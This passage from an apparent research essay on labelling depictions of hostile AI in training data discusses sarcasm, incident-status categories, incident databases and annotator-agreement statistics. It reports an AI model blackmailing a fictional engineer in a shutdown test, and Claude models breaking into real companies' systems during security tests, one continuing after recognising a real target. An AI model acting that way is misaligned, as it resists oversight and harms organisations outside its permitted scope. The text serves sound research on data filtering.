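| Satire | "The company's new assistant ends complaints by ending customers. Satisfaction now stands at 100%." | Companies care more about their figures than about people | Yes |
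| Threat posted as a bit | "beep boop it is i, your smart fridge. i have seen what you eat. tonight i lock the doors" | Nothing much | Yes |

When a label records the author's stance, missing sarcasm can reverse the answer. "Wonderful, another chatbot" is literally praise but is meant as a complaint. Sarcasm matters less when the label records what the text depicts. A satire about an assistant that kills customers and a joke about a fridge that plans to imprison its owner both depict hostile AI. An annotator can label both correctly without deciding how serious the author was, provided that the codebook says jokes count.

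The depiction label does depend on sarcasm when the joke turns a prediction into a denial, as in "Sure, the chatbot that can't count the letters in 'strawberry' is about to enslave us all." This is literally a prediction, but the writer is mocking it. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued in 1981 that irony is a kind of mention, in which speakers echo a thought to show their attitude toward it. On that account, the strawberry remark mentions a claim in order to reject it, but has no quotation marks to signal this, so a classifier that often mislabels mentions will probably mislabel it too.

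Researchers who measure sarcasm detection must first decide whether to count what the author meant as sarcasm (intended sarcasm) or what readers take as sarcasm (perceived sarcasm). The two differ because readers can miss sarcasm or hear it in sincere remarks. Many datasets rely on readers' labels, so they measure only perceived sarcasm. The iSarcasmEval competition of 2022 instead had writers label their own texts, in English and Arabic. The writers also rephrased their sarcastic texts to convey the same message without sarcasm, so that organisers could test whether a program could tell which of the two versions was sarcastic.

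An author's word is the best evidence of what they intended, but it is not clearly the right standard for labelling training data, because a language model usually learns from the text without the author's explanation. If nearly every reader would take a joke about murderous robots at face value, a model may also learn from it as if it were sincere. In that case, how sincere the text seems to readers predicts the risk better than whether the author was joking.

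Readers often disagree about sarcasm, too. In *Hotter and Colder*, Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, label about 800,000 Icelandic blog comments for 25 qualities, including politeness, anger and sarcasm. Volunteers then judged a selection. The model agreed with the volunteers' majority much less on sarcasm (a kappa of 0.23 in the paper's text, but 0.26 in its table) than on politeness (at least 0.80).

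The volunteers barely agreed with one another on sarcasm either, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29, based on just 89 comments that at least two people had labelled. Icelandic has a single word, *kaldhæðni*, for both sarcasm and irony, so volunteers may have had different things in mind. Some of the model's poor result comes from the question itself, because no classifier can closely match the labels of people who disagree with each other.

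The volunteers should have found the task easier because they could read the blog post and the earlier comments, and because the model had rated most of the selected comments as clearly sarcastic or clearly not. Agreement might well be even lower on ordinary comments shown without context. However, GPT-4o mini is far behind current models and Icelandic is a small language, so the result is weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do in English.

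Film reviews provide some indirect evidence on newer models. Wang and Song also gave their four models about 4,900 reviews. People had minimally edited half of the reviews to turn praise into criticism or the reverse. All four models misclassified the same 170 texts, 83 of which were negative reviews that an editor had made positive. The models' explanations consistently cited leftover negativity or sarcasm. The models may have been right, because changing "terrible" to "wonderful" in a scathing review can easily make it sarcastic, whatever the editor intended.

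*HateCheck* leaves out humour because it tests only abilities for which cases with a clear answer could be written. One person interviewed for the paper said of humour that "it's a value judgment thing". A hostile-AI codebook has to cover humour, however, because robot jokes are common on the web.

### When the page doesn't contain the answer

Some cases stay open however carefully an annotator reads. Suppose a crawled page contains only this invented comment:

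"Can't wait for the machines to take over. Any day now."

| Where the comment appeared | What it most likely meant |
|---|---|
| Under a video of a robot falling down a flight of stairs | The machines aren't taking over anything |
| On a forum whose members hope AI will replace humanity | Exactly what it says |
| Under a news story about a corrupt city council | Even a machine would govern better than these people |
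| In a thread about a supermarket's self-service tills | The author dislikes queues, or dislikes the tills |

The words are the same in each case, so training will not help an annotator or a model that sees only the words. The video title or forum name that would show which meaning was intended is often missing by the time a page reaches a training corpus.

The dataset behind the slur study had a similar gap. Whether a slur is affectionate or abusive depends partly on who wrote it, and the post alone seldom shows that. Annotators were therefore told to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur refers to. This let them answer the question, but their labels depend on an assumption that may be false for the real author.

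Someone labelling AI text could likewise tell annotators to assume that writers are sincere unless the text indicates otherwise. This would make labels consistent but count every deadpan joke as a prediction. Assuming that remarks about AI overlords are jokes would be right more often, but would mislabel posts from a forum where people mean them. For counting opinions, it is better to let annotators answer "can't tell" and to report how often they do. For a training-data filter, annotators may not need to decide whether the comment about machines taking over is sincere, since it doesn't show an AI doing anything to anyone.

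## Speculative risk and documented harm

A sincere, factual page can describe an AI attack that happened last week or one its author fears will happen in ten years. Both may depict hostile AI, but a developer could reasonably treat them differently, because removing the report of a past attack also removes a fact. A codebook therefore needs a field for the event's status. Five values cover most pages, illustrated here by invented sentences about the same act.

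| Status | Sentence | What marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Happened | "The agent copied the customer database on 3 May." | Past tense, a date, no hedge |
| Alleged | "The agent copied the customer database, according to the lawsuit." | "according to" |
| Produced in a test | "In a simulation, the agent copied a made-up company's customer database." | "In a simulation", "made-up" |
| Predicted | "Within two years an agent will copy a customer database and sell it." | "will", a future date |
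| Merely possible | "An agent with these permissions could copy the customer database." | "could" |

Choosing between "speculative" and "documented" works for the first and last rows but not for the test, in which a real program copied something but no customer lost anything.

### Incidents and hazards

Organisations that record AI failures already make this kind of distinction. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An event is an AI hazard if it "could plausibly lead to" an incident, a category that includes near misses.

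The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, separates risk from harm differently. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, and an issue as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected." Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has a third scheme, set out in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023). It distinguishes a harm event, in which harm definitely occurred, from a harm issue, in which it did not but there was a reasonable probability that it could have. A near-miss is a harm issue in which the danger was imminent.

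Hoffmann and Frase use the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. The three schemes would classify versions of that story roughly as follows.

| What the text describes | OECD | AI Incident Database | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian | Incident | Incident | Harm event |
| The pedestrian jumps clear | Hazard | Incident | Near-miss |
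| The car crosses an empty junction | Hazard | Probably incident | Harm issue |
| An engineer warns that low sun could blind the camera | Hazard | Issue | Harm issue |

The claim that "incidents doubled" could therefore be true of one database and false of another. The OECD's definition of "hazard" is also too broad to copy into a codebook for training data, because it covers both a car that nearly killed someone and an engineer's worry.

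CSET separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or a violation of rights. When CSET applied this scheme to the AI Incident Database, it distinguished events from issues only for tangible harm, because news reports rarely had enough detail to make the distinction for intangible harm. A hostile-AI codebook would often have the same problem. If a chatbot lies to an auditor who doesn't believe it, annotators can agree that it lied but disagree about whether any harm occurred.

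### How language marks status

Event factuality detection is the task of deciding whether a text presents an event as a fact. The largest dataset for it, *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), contains 112,276 labeled events from 4,480 documents. Annotators chose among five labels: certain, possible, possibly not, certainly not, and impossible to tell. In one of the paper's examples, Alice might celebrate after a play, provided that she wins a medal. The sentence presents the play as a fact, but "might" and "provided that" make the celebration and the win only possibilities.

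When two groups of annotators labelled the same 100 documents, they agreed on 96.1% of events. That sounds almost perfect, but about 94% of all events in the dataset are certain. If the annotators used the five labels in the same proportions as the full dataset, they would agree on 88% of events by chance, which gives

κ ≈ (0.961 − 0.880) / (1 − 0.880) ≈ 0.68

People agree well on status, though the raw percentage overstates how well. Text about AI risk is probably harder to label, because it contains many more events that are only possible.

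Models did much worse on those events. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, found 59% of the possible events, and only 43% of the events it marked as possible had that label. The best specialised model overall found just 38% of the possible events, but 62% of those it marked as possible had that label. Li and colleagues also asked models to pick out the words that signal status, such as "may", and GPT-4 scored less than half as high on this as on labelling the status itself. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so these figures are more useful for deciding which class to test than for estimating today's error rates.

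Status also depends on whose commitment the annotator is judging. In "The lawsuit alleges that the agent copied the database", the lawyers treat the copying as a fact, but the journalist does not commit either way. For this reason, FactBank, an older collection of labelled news text, records each judgement relative to a source. *Neural models of factuality* (2018) recounts that other researchers later relabelled part of FactBank by asking ordinary readers what they believed had happened. A codebook has to specify which standard applies, since readers may take an allegation as proven even when the journalist has carefully avoided saying so.

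Hedging words alone don't reliably show whether a harm is speculative or documented. "The agent could read every email" may mean that it had access or that it might get access. A single "Suppose that" can make the next three pages hypothetical even if they are in plain past tense, and a training window may begin after it. Some writers also hedge out of habit. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026) states that a Claude model "reportedly" compromised a real company's systems. A classifier that relied on that word would label the event as alleged, although Anthropic, the model's developer, had itself disclosed the break-in.

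### How consistently people code incidents

The highest agreement figures come from people sorting incidents that others had already selected. Wei and Zhou (2022), in *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, coded 150 entries from the AI Incident Database by area of application, such as autonomous driving, and by ethical issue, such as privacy. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.94 over 21 variables. For AI recruitment it was 0.43 (0.44 in the paper's table), because one coder put automated dismissals under recruitment and the other put them under AI supervision. Only about ten incidents concerned recruitment, so disagreement over a few dismissals was enough to lower alpha.

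Those coders' task was easy in several ways. They chose incidents with detailed information, derived the categories from those incidents, and met regularly to refine the coding. Some categories with perfect scores, such as smart homes, contained only two incidents. Most importantly, the coders never had to decide whether anything had gone wrong. Two people can agree that a story is about a self-driving car but disagree about whether it describes an accident, a near miss or a worry.

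Annotators agree less as the questions get closer to whether harm is speculative or documented. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement on a random 150. When annotators couldn't tell from a report whether harm had fully materialised, they could add a flag for a plausible worst case. This flag had the lowest agreement of everything measured, and it was the closest to a label for status. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) asked the easier question of which work tasks an incident involved.

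| Source | What people decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and Zhou | Area of application and ethical issue | α = 0.94 on average |
| *The Quiet Path* | Work tasks involved | κ = 0.89 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | α = 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | What kind of failure led to it | α = 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether to flag a plausible worst case | κ = 0.58 |

The rows differ in material and number of categories, so their order is suggestive at best. Even the lower rows describe entries that a database had already accepted, whereas annotators working on ordinary web pages would first have to find the events.

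Two of the disagreements are directly relevant to hostile AI. Jiao and colleagues' annotators had particular trouble separating improper use of a system from malicious use, which is a judgement about intent. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than tangible ones. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, which some people would call an inconvenience and others emotional distress. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that repeated work on definitions and examples reduced such variation but did not eliminate it.

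Language models can approach human agreement on the easier questions. In *The Quiet Path*, a model's kappa against the researchers' agreed labels rose from 0.76 to 0.97 after they refined the prompt. But they measured both figures on the same 100 incidents, so the gain may partly reflect fitting the prompt to those cases. Severity of harm is harder to rate. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that a Claude model's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. Mylius had the model rate severity only from structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors.

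A count of harms can be badly wrong if it mixes individual cases with safety tests and general warnings. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated how many conversations a year involve a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matches for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were broader accounts, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. Two of the broader accounts caused almost all of the rise in the estimated number of harmful conversations, from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. A search of the OECD's database found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates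 and broader accounts.

### Four hard cases

The OECD also runs a monitor that applies its definitions to the world's news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models do the labelling. A small model discards events that seem unrelated, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. Entries include a generated reason for the label, so readers can see how the monitor applied the definitions to difficult events.

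| Case | Status | By the OECD's definitions | Depicts hostile AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model blackmails a fictional engineer | Produced in a test | Hazard | Yes |
| Models break into outside companies | Happened | Incident | Depends on the account |
| A benefits algorithm wrongly accuses families | Happened | Incident | No |
| A forecast narrates an AI takeover | Predicted | Hazard at most | Yes |

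The OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025) labels the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test a hazard because no direct harm had occurred. It also lists workers as affected and psychological harm among the harm types, although the engineer threatened in the test was fictional. The OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) gives the same label to similar behaviour by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in simulations. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) mentions the fictional test only below the headline, so an annotator who saw the headline alone would probably choose "happened", though the hostile-AI label is "yes" either way.

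On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had disclosed a similar case nine days earlier. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) labels Anthropic's case an incident and treats the unauthorised access as direct harm to property. A later entry on several developers, the OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), applies the same label even to attacks that did no damage, because it counts unauthorised access and attempted harm as enough. That stretches the definition, since a failed attempt looks more like a hazard, though breaking in is arguably a harm in itself.

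Whether these events count as hostile depends on which account an annotator reads. The OECD's summary attributes the events to a misconfigured test, which sounds like an accident. The AI Incident Database's entry adds that Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking in four runs after recognising that its target was probably a real company. Under a definition that covers harm an AI chose or accepted in pursuing its goal, the second account qualifies and the first probably does not. Both accounts can be accurate. An annotator should label each text as written, even if two reports of the same event get different labels.

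The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, using a risk model that treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. Hoffmann and Frase count the resulting debts as tangible harm and the unequal treatment as intangible harm. Many children went into foster care, as Paeth and colleagues recount, and the government resigned. This is among the gravest documented harms involving an algorithm. An article about it would often express a negative stance toward AI, but it would not depict hostile AI, because the model did not choose to act against anyone.

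Much documented harm is probably like this. In Jiao and colleagues' data, harm to children occurred most often alongside misuse, poor governance and deployment problems, rather than defects in the model. In one case, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A developer who filtered out portrayals of hostile AI would keep almost all such reports.

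A narrative forecast can show a machine killing people in great detail, so it counts as a depiction of hostile AI even though the events have not happened. A sentence such as "AI may pose catastrophic risks" does not count, because it describes no machine doing anything. In their research on AI incidents, Jiao and colleagues excluded speculative claims without an observed event, and the OECD's definition of a hazard requires an event or circumstance that could lead to harm. A codebook that took its scope from incident databases would therefore leave out the forecasts that started the worry about self-fulfilling misalignment.

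### When events overtake a page

The OECD's *AI Cybersecurity Models Raise Global Security Concerns* (2026), an entry from 14 April, covers new models from OpenAI and Anthropic that can find software vulnerabilities. Its summary ends "No actual harm has occurred yet." By the end of July, break-ins by AI models had been documented. Some that Anthropic disclosed dated from as early as April, so a model may already have entered a real company's systems when the OECD published that sentence. The sentence concerned only the misuse of two particular products, so break-ins by other models don't refute it. But an annotator who labelled the page in August, knowing about the break-ins, might well give it a different status from one who had labelled it in May.

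The editors of the AI Incident Database faced the same problem with facial recognition. By 2022 they had received at least nine reports about systems that Israeli forces used at Palestinian checkpoints, but they held these back because nobody had yet documented a misidentification. McGregor and colleagues explain that if someone did, the editors could add the accumulated reports to a new incident. This would change the reports' status even though their text stayed the same.

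Labels can also change because of how a database works. The OECD's monitor gives each event the label that most of its articles received, so two new articles can turn an incident into a hazard. The monitor collects articles for four days, and later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. Anthropic's July disclosure appeared again on 1 September, in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The AI Incident Database gave each of the three breached organisations its own entry, and dated all three to 30 July because Anthropic had not disclosed when each break-in occurred. A chart based on those dates would show a burst of break-ins in July, although some happened months earlier.

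A codebook can avoid most of this by including two questions. The first is what status the text gives the event, and the answer changes only if the text does. Li and colleagues' annotators answered this question, since they were told to ignore outside knowledge. The second is what is now known about the event, and any answer needs a date and later revision. The first question is usually enough for filtering training data, because the model will be trained on the April page as written, but a researcher counting real attacks needs the second.

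### Do accurate reports belong in the category?

If text about treacherous AI makes models treacherous, true text is not obviously safer than fiction. A report on the July break-ins may even be riskier than a novel, because it describes what real language models very like the one in training did when they had the chance, and it often names Claude. A model might reasonably treat such a report as better evidence about its own likely behaviour than a story about HAL 9000. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, article-like documents also changed models' behaviour more than rewritten stories did, but the two differed in too many ways to show that factual style was the cause.

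The objection is that filtering out these reports removes true information about AI. A model that had read none of them might assure a hospital's security staff that no AI system had ever broken into an outside organisation. The filtered corpus would make AI look better than it is, because it would keep product announcements but not break-ins. The company doing the filtering would sometimes be the one whose model had misbehaved. These reports also tend to describe how people responded. Anthropic, for example, searched its own test records for further cases and later published an assessment of what its models had done. A model trained on the coverage might therefore learn that people treat such conduct as a failure and look for it. No experiment has yet compared accurate reports with invented ones to see which effect is stronger.

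Exempting accurate reports would weaken a filter more if models learn more from a credible report than from a page of fiction. The OECD's monitor detects about 30 incidents and hazards a day, or 11,000 a year, and many of those involve no hostile machine. Even with dozens of articles about each, this is a small amount of text compared with decades of novels, film summaries and forum posts. The exemption would leave most of the filter's effect intact if every page had the same influence, but the exempted pages could matter most if models learn more from true accounts of systems like themselves.

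The label should still include accurate reports, because it records what a text depicts, and a separate status field lets a developer keep them. A developer can also easily limit their influence by removing repetitive coverage. The AI Incident Database lists 16 reports under Incident 1627, most of them news stories about the same announcement. A developer could keep Anthropic's own account and one or two independent ones, drop the rest, and lose very little of what is known about the break-in.

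## How far annotators agree

No study seems to have published an agreement figure for "hostile AI portrayal", on either reading of the phrase. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people coded newspaper coverage of AI or judged writers' stances on other subjects. The newspaper studies provide little information about how well coders agreed on threats. The stance studies report agreement in more detail, but on topics such as electric cars and euthanasia.

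### Newspaper coverage of AI

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz paid crowd workers to label more than 8,000 *New York Times* paragraphs from 1986 to 2016 that mentioned AI or robots. They used paragraphs because they expected workers to overlook the relevant passage in a whole article, while a single sentence might refer to AI only as "it". Three workers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic about AI, then ticked any hopes and concerns it expressed. One of the listed concerns, loss of control of powerful AI, had Skynet as an example and is close to a depiction of hostile AI.

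Workers agreed 70% of the time on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic, a figure not corrected for chance. To check the workers' labels, the researchers reread the paragraphs flagged for one concern, military uses of AI. They did not do the same for loss of control, which came up only 231 times in thirty years of coverage.

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, had three graduate students code 399 articles for tone, for topics such as "threat", and for specific risks, including runaway technology. They tested reliability on 40 articles and report a single average for all the codes, 0.8 on an index that Perreault and Leigh devised in 1989. For a code with k options, the index is

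I = √((Po − 1/k) × k / (k − 1))

where Po is raw agreement. On a yes-or-no code, a value of 0.8 means that coders agreed on 82% of articles. If each coder said yes to half of the articles, kappa would be 0.64. But if each said yes to only 10%, they would agree on 82% by chance alone, and kappa would be zero. Threat was the main topic of 34 of the 399 articles, so the 40 test articles probably included about three of these, too few to measure agreement on that code.

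In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) had eleven trained coders sort arguments about AI in Swiss, German, British and American newspapers by theme and by whether they favoured AI. One category covered apocalyptic views, such as the fear that AI will overrule humanity or wipe it out. In a test on 110 articles, kappa for all the categories together was 0.70, using a version that assumes guesses would spread evenly over the options, which corresponds to about 73% raw agreement.

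Zai and colleagues also ran a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, over the same coverage. Human coders found mostly favourable positions on progress and the economy, while the program found mostly unfavourable ones. The team attributes this difference to the program's insensitivity to context. A researcher's conclusion about whether the press favours AI could therefore depend on the labelling method.

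In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to label the tone and moral of about 8,900 news articles. People rated only the relevance of the models' keywords for the moral, on a sample of 100 articles. They rated 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's as at least moderately relevant. This test is easy to pass because "risk", "trust" and "greed" could all be relevant to the same story, so it doesn't show that two people would choose the same word.

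### Stance, sentiment and stigma

Agreement figures are easier to find in stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text is for, against or neutral toward a named target. *Mawqif-XT* (Albalawi, Albadi et al., 2026) contains labelled Arabic tweets about women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (Mohanty, Sabadyn et al., 2026) covers news about the war in Ukraine. *A Context-Aware Dataset for Stance Detection in Bioethical Controversies on Reddit* (Huang, Dai et al., 2026) contains comments on abortion, gene editing and similar subjects. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang et al., 2026) deals with the related question of whether a text stigmatises people with mental illness.

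| Source | Task | Text | Annotators | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | Optimism or pessimism about AI | Newspaper paragraphs | 3 | Raw agreement | 70% |
| Chuan and colleagues | All codes, including tone and threat | Newspaper articles | 3 | Perreault and Leigh's index | 0.80 |
| Zai and colleagues | Theme and position on AI | Newspaper articles | 11 | Brennan and Prediger's kappa | 0.70 |
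| Albalawi and colleagues | Stance | Arabic tweets | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.564 |
| Albalawi and colleagues | Sentiment | Arabic tweets | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.485 |
| Albalawi and colleagues | Sarcasm | Arabic tweets | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.526 |
| Mohanty and colleagues | Stance | War news | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.77 |
| Huang and colleagues | Stance | Reddit comments | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.82 |
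| Friðriksdóttir and colleagues | Sentiment | Icelandic blog comments | 2 or more | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.64 |
| Baes and colleagues | Presence of stigma | News and Reddit posts | 3 | Gwet's AC1 | 0.40 |

About two thirds of the stance disagreements over the Arabic tweets were about whether the author had taken a side, with one annotator choosing "none" and another choosing "favor" or "against". Yet "none" was the final label for only 13% of the tweets. Annotators labeling negative stance toward AI would probably have the same trouble with articles that describe a risk without showing how much it concerns the author.

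Agreement also depended on the subject. Kappa for the tweets was 0.71 on the school year but 0.48 on both women driving and electric cars. Alpha was 0.83 for gene editing, the Reddit topic most like AI. The Reddit annotators could see the post each comment answered, which may have raised agreement. Huang and colleagues found that the remaining disagreements came mainly from irony, exaggeration and other indirect ways of taking a side.

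### How the choice of measure changes the result

The table's last column can't be used as a ranking because the measures define chance agreement differently. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an extreme example. Pairs of scientists judged whether 568 comments by human peer reviewers were correct, and agreed on 84.7% of them. Cohen's kappa for these judgements was 0.12, while Gwet's AC1, another common measure, was 0.81.

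Kappa and AC1 share a formula and differ only in how they calculate chance agreement, Pe. AC1 sets it to 2q(1 − q), where q is the annotators' average rate of using one of the two labels. If two annotators each answer "correct" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82% for kappa and 18% for AC1. With a rare label, AC1 can be high simply because the annotators agree on the many documents neither flags.

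The choice matters a great deal for the stigma study. In its third round of labelling, a new annotator replaced one of the three, and AC1 for the whole group fell from 0.62 to 0.22. The newcomer flagged 66.7% of the texts, while the other two flagged 30.0% and 24.7%. Baes and colleagues attribute the fall to the newcomer. Their published figures are enough to reconstruct how each pair of annotators labelled the 150 texts.

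| Pair | Both flagged | Only the first flagged | Only the second flagged | AC1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning annotators A and B | 18 | 27 | 19 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| A and the newcomer | 38 | 7 | 62 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| B and the newcomer | 35 | 2 | 65 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Measured by AC1, the returning annotators, A and B, agreed fairly well with each other and hardly at all with the newcomer, but kappa was similarly low for all three pairs. A and B both flagged only 18 of the 64 texts that at least one of them flagged, while the newcomer flagged nearly everything they did and many more texts. Calculated the same way, the average kappa was 0.25 in the second round and 0.22 in the third. The newcomer clearly had a lower threshold, but the team had also agreed poorly on which texts were stigmatising before the newcomer joined. The rounds aren't strictly comparable, because the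 researchers also introduced a new decision rule in the third.

### What kappa implies for precision

For a yes-or-no label, kappa also determines how often one annotator's flags will satisfy another. Suppose that two annotators each flag a share p of the documents, and that both flag a share a. If the second annotator's labels count as the truth, the first annotator's precision is a/p. They disagree on a share 2(p − a) of the documents, so

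Po = 1 − 2(p − a)

Pe = p² + (1 − p)²

Putting these into the formula for kappa gives

κ = (a − p²) / (p(1 − p))

and therefore

precision = a/p = p + κ(1 − p)

When the label is rare, p is close to zero and precision is close to kappa.

Two annotators can agree on 90% of documents and still reject half of each other's flags. Suppose each flags 100 of 1,000 documents and they disagree on 100. Each annotator alone flagged 50 of those 100, which leaves 50 documents that both flagged. Precision is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

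| Kappa | Precision if each flags 1% | If each flags 10% | If each flags 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 41% | 46% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 82% | 90% |

A classifier that copied one annotator perfectly would score the same against a second annotator as the first annotator does. The same calculation applies to test sets. Tice and colleagues tuned their blocklist until it caught all 230 positives among 529 labelled documents. If a second person had labelled those documents, found the same number of positives and agreed with the first labels at a kappa of 0.6, the two sets of labels would have shared about 178 positives. The blocklist might then have missed some of the roughly 52 documents that only the second person labelled positive.

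The formula needs a two-way label, so the stance figures above, which come from three-way choices, are only a loose guide to what it would give for hostile AI. It also assumes that both annotators flag at about the same rate. In the stigma study, B made 37 flags and the newcomer made 100. The newcomer's flags included 35 of B's 37, yet kappa between them was 0.24.

Agreement also depends on how the sample was chosen. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators judged whether prompts to a chatbot were harmful, and kappa was 0.55 after the researchers reduced a four-point scale to two points. They had deliberately chosen prompts that a strong safety classifier got wrong, so people might agree more on ordinary prompts. For a label as rare as hostile AI, a project will usually search for likely positives instead of sampling at random, as Baes and colleagues did after finding no stigma in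 85% of their first, random sample. Kappa on such a sample could be higher or lower than on a web crawl, because searching adds both clear positives and borderline cases.

A second annotator may be a worse standard than a careful consensus, and the votes Fast and Horvitz collected on military uses of AI show how much the two can differ. When the researchers reread the paragraphs with at least one vote, they accepted 81% of them, including all those with two or more votes. However, only 59% of the accepted paragraphs had at least two votes, and only 18% had all three. These figures imply that another worker would confirm a given vote about 47% of the time, whereas the researchers upheld about 88% of votes. Workers disagreed mostly because some overlooked a military use, and much less often because some saw one that wasn't there. The researchers reread only paragraphs that someone had already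 flagged, which may have made them too lenient.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreements arise because an annotator overlooks a relevant passage through carelessness or haste, which is understandable when the pay is 15 cents a paragraph. Others arise because the rules are unclear, or because people who understand the rules still interpret a text differently. The computational linguist Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that researchers too readily treat disagreement as error, and proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels.

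A project can tell these causes apart, at least roughly, by having the same annotators relabel some documents a few weeks later. Careless annotators will often contradict their earlier answers, while those with a settled opinion will repeat them. If annotators are consistent with themselves and a clearer rule then makes them agree with each other, the old rule was probably the cause of the disagreement.

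Overlapping categories are a common source of disagreement. When two experts labelled the topics of the war news, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.87 for public opinion but only 0.55 for policy and 0.48 for politics. Mohanty and colleagues attribute the low scores to overlap between policy and politics, and suggest that merging the two may give a more reliable label. In the stigma study, the rules had to separate texts that display stigma from texts that merely discuss it, which is again the problem of use and mention. Among the few texts that all three annotators considered stigmatising, they agreed much better on the kind of stigma than they had on whether texts were stigmatising at all. Annotators of hostile AI might likewise disagree more about whether a gloomy essay depicts a hostile machine than about whether the machine lies or kills.

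*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) offers evidence on both carelessness and unclear rules. The study compared three people with three language models that had read a detailed written definition. Both groups judged the intent in 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of tests for harmful behaviour. On harassment, the people did not all agree on the label for 43 conversations per 1,000, and the models for 38. On non-violent crime, the figures were 301 for the people and 84 for the models.

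The researchers then examined 91 cases in which the majority of people disagreed with the majority of models about intent. They found two systematic failures by the human annotators, and think that training annotators better would probably reduce one of them. This suggests that the disagreement came more from how people applied the definition than from a difference in values. But agreement among models trained on similar text is weak evidence that the models were right.

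Annotators' opinions can also shift their labels. In a 1985 experiment, Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news about the 1982 massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the coverage was biased against its own side. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. People who work in AI might therefore see hostility in an article that critics of AI consider mild, or the reverse.

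Lower agreement on a divisive subject doesn't prove that the annotators' opinions are the cause, however. On the Reddit comments, alpha was 0.74 for mandatory vaccination and 0.96 for clinical trials. Their views on vaccination might explain the gap, but so might the way people argue about it, with more sarcasm and fewer plain statements.

Annotators' opinions of AI probably affect a label for negative stance toward AI more than a label for depictions of hostile AI. Annotators can see that a ship's computer has killed the crew whatever they think about AI policy. But their opinions may affect how they label the hospital robot that fights off a thief, because someone who thinks that machines must never resist people may call it hostile when others call it brave. No study seems to have measured annotators' attitudes to AI and then compared their labels, though a short questionnaire before the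 labelling would be enough. If the most worried annotators flagged twice as many documents as the least worried, averaging their labels would hide a disagreement about what the category means.

### Language models as annotators

A language model can apply a codebook to far more documents than people can, but its labels may not match theirs. On stance in the war news, Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had a kappa of 0.62 with one annotator and 0.58 with the other, compared with 0.77 between the two people. When it labelled topics, its reported confidence averaged 0.91, compared with 0.80 for the experts. It was just as high on the topics where agreement was poor, so it would be a bad guide to which labels need checking.

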